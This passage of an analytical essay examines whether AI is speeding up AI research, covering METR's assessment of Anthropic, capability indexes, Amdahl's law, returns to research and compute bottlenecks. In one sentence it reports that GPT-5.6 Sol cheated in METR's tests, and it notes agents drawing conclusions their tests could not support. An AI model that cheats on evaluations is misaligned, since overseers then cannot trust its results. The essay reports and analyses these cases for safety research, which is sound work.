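The agents failed most clearly at judging their own results. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small dataset and gave up when the test failed. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The data agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

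Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented data, although GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. The agents readily dropped exciting claims that their experiments didn't support, but they were bad at telling whether an idea was wrong or the test was too weak to show that it was right.

Some OpenAI staff report similar problems, telling the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One researcher, though, had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. METR's November results are consistent with the staff's criticisms. According to Faisal, no model met the human standard on work that depends on judgement rather than a checkable answer.

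How quickly this gap closes may depend on how well AI can review research. In the trial, AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research, much as they already use automatic tests to train them to write better code. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers to try this on, both bad, so the trial couldn't show whether the reviewers would recognize good research.

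## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Agents that can't judge their own results can still save time for the people who do. The second premise of the argument for runaway progress is that this help speeds up the development of better models.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

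### Inside Anthropic

METR's researchers saw training records, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on agents, and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The most important unreleased models have the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

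METR's main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts these numbers until they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. In a simple version, a model with ability a gets this share of the answers right on a benchmark with difficulty d:

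share correct = 1/(1 + e^(d − a))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the answers right. A model one unit above the difficulty gets 73 per cent right, and a model three units above gets 95 per cent. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link them. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

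Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. METR concludes that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. That conclusion assumes that a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as it does lower down, which is hard to check.

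METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version came out near two. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests.

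Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi writes that with only the public models, someone could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate of 1.9 therefore depends on a few models that outsiders can't test.

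AECI also mainly covers tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR doesn't know whether messier work has sped up as much, and the index could be too high or too low. Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above its predecessor, Mythos 5, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but it did far better than earlier models on a test of how well they could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

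### What caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already adding compute before October 2025, and continuing at the same rate would have kept the trend roughly straight.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times.

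METR could publish little of the reasoning behind that guess. The speed-up seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, as 80,000 Hours notes. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for so long. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the trend changed, which weakens the timing as evidence that AI caused the speed-up.

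Staff told METR in interviews that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research by itself. One said it helps find promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This approach makes sense for agents that are better at running experiments than at judging them.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

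Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

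Anthropic's public position was already changing. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

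In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing contains the same conclusion, based partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress, but crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

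### A late start or a bigger model

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, then 29 points is a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a reason to doubt that coding agents caused the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Epoch's public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their progress sped up by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

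This is the most serious challenge to METR's explanation. It fits the lower figure METR got when it included other companies, and METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first, but it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, whereas help from steadily improving models should keep raising it. METR sees signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, but one year of data is too little to settle the question.

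80,000 Hours describes a different objection from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Roughly, if 8 of the year's 29 points came from the larger run, the other 21 would be 1.4 times the old 15.

METR's finding on compute doesn't fully answer Ord. A company can increase its compute at a steady average rate but put much of the increase into one very large model, which would make progress look unusually fast in the year that includes that model. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits the data quite well. METR had already argued that a jump alone doesn't fit the data well.

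Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the one that Anthropic left in. That is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4. The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers some independent support. He checked the comparison with other companies against public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but was convinced by it.

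The disagreement is mostly about how much AI is speeding up progress. If Ord's estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up is right and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the gain, AI is still making Anthropic's progress about a third faster.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In October, those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that multiple for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users reported a median multiple of 2 and a mean above 3, according to figures quoted on wunan's forum page.

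Infobae reports that METR treats the latest answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, which people answered with little effort. Also, even if employees work faster, their company may not speed up by the same amount.

Even if every answer were accurate, progress need not speed up 12-fold. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI makes 52 days' worth of the work 12 times faster. Those 52 days shrink to 4.3, but the other 48 stay as they were, so the project now takes 52.3 days and the whole goes 1.9 times faster. The general formula is called Amdahl's law:

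overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster it goes.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That work goes 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 per cent | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80 per cent | 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20 |

In the first row, doubling the speed of the affected work hardly changes the total. Waiting for a training run or for available chips can easily fill the other 48 days. So staff reports could double in a few months without the company's pace changing much.

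METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites a real example from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which made one heavily used piece of code 23 per cent faster and thereby cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1 per cent. By the formula, that code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

However, nobody measured the 52 per cent, which is just the share that makes the two numbers agree. If 70 per cent of the work went three times faster, the overall speedup would also be about 1.9, so METR's result can't show whether the staff are right about the factor of 12.

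The calculation also has to account for compute, because models improve when companies train them with more of it. Suppose half of Anthropic's old rate of 15 points a year came from growing compute and half from research. If compute's contribution stayed the same, research would have to contribute 2.8 times as much to raise the total to 1.9 times the old rate. For that to happen, about 70 per cent of the research work would have to go 12 times faster. This is partly why METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising.

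There are also good reasons to doubt the figure of 12. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose the question it put to staff and how long they spent answering.

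People may also count output that they would not have produced without AI. If charts become ten times quicker to make, a researcher makes more of them, and the extra ones usually matter less. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times faster, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

Counts of code have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, the increase still implies that individual researchers produce more than twice as much. Some of his colleagues disagree.

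### The public record

Public data show that AI progress has accelerated across the industry, but most of the acceleration came too early for agents to have caused it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to historical data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

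Epoch's September index data show no second change of that size. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At double the 14-point rate, it would have gained about 30 points over those 13 months instead of 17.

This is decent evidence against a sudden doubling across the industry, but weak evidence about the most recent months. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 working days for every day of human work, but before June they had worked less in total than the staff. Research done over the summer would mostly affect models released later. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, which contributed a good deal to METR's result.

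METR has also looked for acceleration outside the companies. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush compared rates of discovery in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation before and after January 2026.

Security showed the sharpest rise. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so many of the additional ones may be minor, or attackers may not have started using them yet.

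Mathematics probably sped up too, but the gain is harder to measure. Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. People working with AI also solved three problems from well-known lists that predate these systems, including one about the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

The optimisation records are closest to AI research, and they show no clear acceleration. Cunningham and Rush tracked seven, including contests to train small models as fast as possible, the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven. In one of those two, a race to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, an improvement that was not unusually large for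 that contest.

Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, since researchers have reported striking results from AI on such problems. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Another is secrecy, since an AI company has a strong reason to keep a faster training method to itself. If secrecy is the main reason, the public record would miss the kind of progress METR was looking for at Anthropic. Agents collected and analysed all of the note's data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

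Ramez Naam claimed in September that there was no visible acceleration. This holds up reasonably well for the public data he had, but not for every company. On METR's evidence, Anthropic has very probably sped up on well-specified tasks, and even Ord's lower estimate is an acceleration.

The study doesn't settle Naam's main concern, the gap between benchmarks and real work, because METR's index mostly doesn't cover real work. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published detailed figures on everyday use as OpenAI has. Such figures would show whether Anthropic's agents have also got better at the jobs its researchers give them.

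## Would the speed-up sustain itself?

Progress at Anthropic may have doubled in pace, but the company was also adding staff and chips. The third premise of the argument for runaway progress is that feedback from better AI would keep progress accelerating without such additions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

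An outbreak grows if its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1, and otherwise dies out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI, comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The number could pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, so the doubling at Anthropic doesn't show whether the speed-up would sustain itself.

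### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in farming and drug development.

This doesn't show that progress would fade once AI did the research, because the research workforce would then grow along with the technology. The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for fully automated progress to accelerate. When progress is steady, as Cunningham and colleagues show, r is simply the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled about four times, which puts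 r at around 5. Ideas got much harder to find, and r was still well above 1. (Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower.)

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this reasoning to AI in 2025. They compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Training efficiency improves when it takes less compute to reach a given performance, and they measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 divided by log 2, or about 1.6. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9.

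Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Halving both the power on research labour (λ) and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) would leave r unchanged but lengthen the 17 months to about 32.

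The data behind r are weak. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes the values at which progress would fade. Author counts can be too low or too high, since a narrow count misses people in neighbouring fields and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also highlights how hard it is to get good estimates for the most advanced AI.

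A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some of the best algorithms, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in big training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped adding compute, better algorithms might achieve much less than they have so far, and the true r would be lower. But most estimates leave out gains from later stages of training and from better scaffolds, and including these would raise r. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, but it can't support a figure as precise as 1.4.

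### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them might simply wait in a queue. How much they could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard economic model, with both inputs weighted equally:

research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

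Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. If labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is 0. When σ is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, even if labour rises a millionfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In those years, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of their spending. This suggests that compute can readily replace labour. This version of the model gives a σ of 2.58.

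Their second version counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models. A company with 10,000 chips for research can run ten experiments at once if its biggest model needs 1,000 chips, but only one if its next model needs all 10,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive faster than wages rose, and σ was estimated at about zero. More efficient algorithms don't get around the limit on experiments in this version, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion.

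When σ is below 1, an explosion from software alone is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whether the speed-up would sustain itself therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is unclear. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might help them do it better, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale.

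The second estimate is particularly fragile. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and every year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The two sources may classify spending differently, but their ratios of research to training, 1 to 3 and 9 to 1, are far apart. If the ratio changed over the decade, the near-zero result could disappear.

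### Data

Language models learned mostly from text people had already written. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, AI companies have partly got round this by training models on their own attempts, which software can check. AI research suits this method reasonably well, because an agent can change a small model and measure whether the change helped. In biology, checking an attempt may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

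Researchers disagree about how far better algorithms reduce the need for data. Some find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which includes better filtering of training text and heavy spending on new material. If he is right, the loop needs agents that can produce new training material. OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks of this kind without help, so this part of the loop depends heavily on people.

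A shortage of data could also limit an acceleration to certain subjects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve rapidly in optimisation and mathematics but much more slowly at jobs where success is hard to check. The acceleration might still spread more widely, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

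### Tasks that resist automation

By Amdahl's law, research can't go more than ten times faster while people still do a tenth of the work. AI would have to take on half of that tenth to double the limit. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the human share keeps shrinking, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states this condition more generally. In its model, the long-run growth of research capacity follows the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute and the disappearance of tasks that only people can do. Making AI cheaper to run speeds up only the first. A company with a billion cheap agents could still have to wait for the few people who decide which results to believe.

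An acceleration can also stall if AI improves only part of the system. Suppose training involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and agents make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on that step can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, but some of that work has limited room for improvement, since software that uses a chip at half its possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

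Nobody has good data on which research tasks will hold out longest, though judging results is an obvious candidate.

### Steps that take a fixed time

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If progress speeds up as Chan and colleagues calculate, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A company that needed a new three-month run for each advance could not keep to that schedule. At ten times today's pace, the model from each three-month run would have to deliver as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

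Companies can shorten the wait by improving models they have already trained or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow steps would hold back progress. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought larger gains. But the delays make the last part of the 17-month calculation hard to believe, and Ord's analysis of generation times also gives reason to doubt it.

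### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most explicit estimate of the loop's present strength. They multiply three numbers:

- r, which they put at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year.
- The rise in research effort that comes with one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- The number of ECI points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5.

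The product has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself, so one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close that is, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Studies from the time of the older model found no clear benefit to programmers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop's strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then another 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. The loop is therefore "not currently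 strong enough" to sustain itself, but it can still more than double the pace of progress.

The verdict is sensitive to the first number. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 3-fold a year for the first stage of training to 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. The threshold moves with them:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
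| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |
| 10-fold | 6-fold | 1.3 | 12 per cent |

In the third row, the estimated 9 per cent is already enough, but that estimate is probably too high, because staff tend to overstate their gains and labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their input figures are, and they think the benefit of each extra point is rising.

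Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. A different estimate of the productivity gain could explain most of a gap this large. Technical workers in METR's survey put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent a point, which would leave the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will soon be strong enough. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

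The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely. A November post on the blog Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises their argument. AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Both findings are credible and lower the chance of an explosion, but they don't exclude one, since chip research also became steadily more expensive while r stayed well above 1.

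### Loops that feed one another

All these estimates concern software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies several feedback loops at once. Better AI can help design better chips, which make it possible to run more AI. Several loops can together sustain the speed-up even if each is too weak to do so on its own.

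Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6 per cent and hardware progress by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6 per cent and software progress by 0.5 per cent. Neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so together they can sustain an acceleration. With more fields, the acceleration sustains itself if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

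Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. This finding corrects the pessimistic estimates, which may measure only part of the feedback. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, creating another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is clearly already happening at individual companies.

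These wider loops are much slower, though. A company can start using a new model almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build. AI companies also still get most of their money from investors, who may lose patience. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that depended on hardware would probably give people more warning.

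### Patel's case from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI models will soon make the same rapid progress in AI research that they have made in mathematics. In passages that the Noahpinion post quotes, he recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI reported that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and Patel says it took 88 hours. He thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible: answers can be checked, models can practise thousands of times, and much of the work involves trying many ideas and combining insights from neighbouring fields.

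Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects the pace to increase radically. Current models already work about ten times faster than people. They also don't sleep or take weekends off, so he estimates each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today.

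Patel's example points to a weakness in the loop estimates, which average over the past. An average of AI's usefulness to mathematicians between 2023 and 2025 would have badly underestimated what came next, and the same could be true of AI research. His comparison is less convincing when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power and near certainty, whereas testing an idea for a new model may take thousands of chips, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. If the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right, 50 times as much thinking would bring hardly any extra progress. Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman at the most formal parts of mathematics, but he doesn't expect this to bring superhuman judgement everywhere else.

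In a follow-up post, Naam argued that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. How much they add depends on λ, which accounts for duplicated work. A thousand times as many researchers make progress 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only 16 times as fast if it is 0.4. With the average λ of 1.4 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would be 16,000 times as fast, which is a good reason not to extend that estimate to millions of agents. Copies of one model are also likely to have similar ideas, so they may duplicate one another's work more than people do.

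Enough AI agents could still make up for even steep diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for duplication and for ideas getting harder to find. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people. Progress could therefore speed up this much even if a great deal of the effort were wasted, as long as a shortage of chips didn't hold the agents back.

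### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad made several of these points in 2024, when there was much less data on how AI affects AI research. He argued that a claim as strong as the intelligence explosion hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence, and that many of Nick Bostrom's examples described rapid progress without giving a reason to expect it. More evidence is now available, including METR's study of Anthropic, but it is still far from the standard he asked for.

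Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find. Bostrom had claimed that a roughly constant design effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months, but Thorstad was right that the effort had grown enormously. Even so, the loop can sustain itself if r is above 1, as it seems to have been in chip research and may be in AI research.

Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks has held up best. He thought growth in one input would run into a shortage of another, and two years later nobody knows whether compute for experiments is such a bottleneck. His point about the physical limits of chips matters less for the near future, because software has improved so much without new hardware. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

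His last objection is that exponential growth in computing has usually produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. AI fits this pattern when measured in ECI points, since each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15. But Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. On that scale, ten times the compute makes the tasks AI can complete eight times longer, which is nearly proportional. Benchmark curves can't settle the objection, because the answer changes with the scale. The loop depends on how much more research each extra point makes possible.

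### The measurement that would settle most

Researchers know least about how much a slightly better model raises research output. A company could estimate this by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then comparing their progress after a few months. Giving half the teams in each group twice as much compute would also help show whether chips are the bottleneck. Such a trial would be expensive, and no company wants to hold back half its researchers. To study the compute question more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

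It would also help to know what share of research spending goes on running AI, because the benefit of a better model depends on that share if companies spend their budgets sensibly. Older estimates of how far a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one imply that one ECI point raises research effort by 0.15 to 0.3 per cent for each percentage point of that share. The share would therefore have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues could find no published figure for what any company spends on running AI for research.

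## One superhuman mind or a slower, social change?

The loop inside AI companies makes better AI, but the argument for runaway progress also depends on a fourth premise, that the resulting systems will change society faster than society can adapt. Some critics reject this premise because they think intelligence grows through groups and institutions, so no single machine will leave everyone else behind. Others accept that models may improve very quickly but expect firms and governments to need decades to make much use of them.

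### Intelligence as a group achievement

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short article for *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think the usual picture of the singularity, "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it reaches godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, so the next will come from many agents and people working together.

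In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let each generation start from what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored some of that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, so the accounting system was, in their view, more intelligent than he was. Language models continue this sequence because companies train them on its written record.

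They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" in the next stage, as eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of agents form and dissolve groups many times a day. One person might direct a hundred agents, or an agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results.

The history is more complicated than they suggest. Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which they cite for primates, links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains improved too. They are also a little unfair to Vinge and Kurzweil, whom they cite for the idea of a single mind. Vinge thought computer networks might become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines.

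The economist Glen Weyl goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. A chip company can design things that no individual could, but companies have existed for centuries without an intelligence explosion. One reason is that a company can't copy its best engineer, a limit that doesn't apply to a company that runs on AI agents.

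### An argument inside one model

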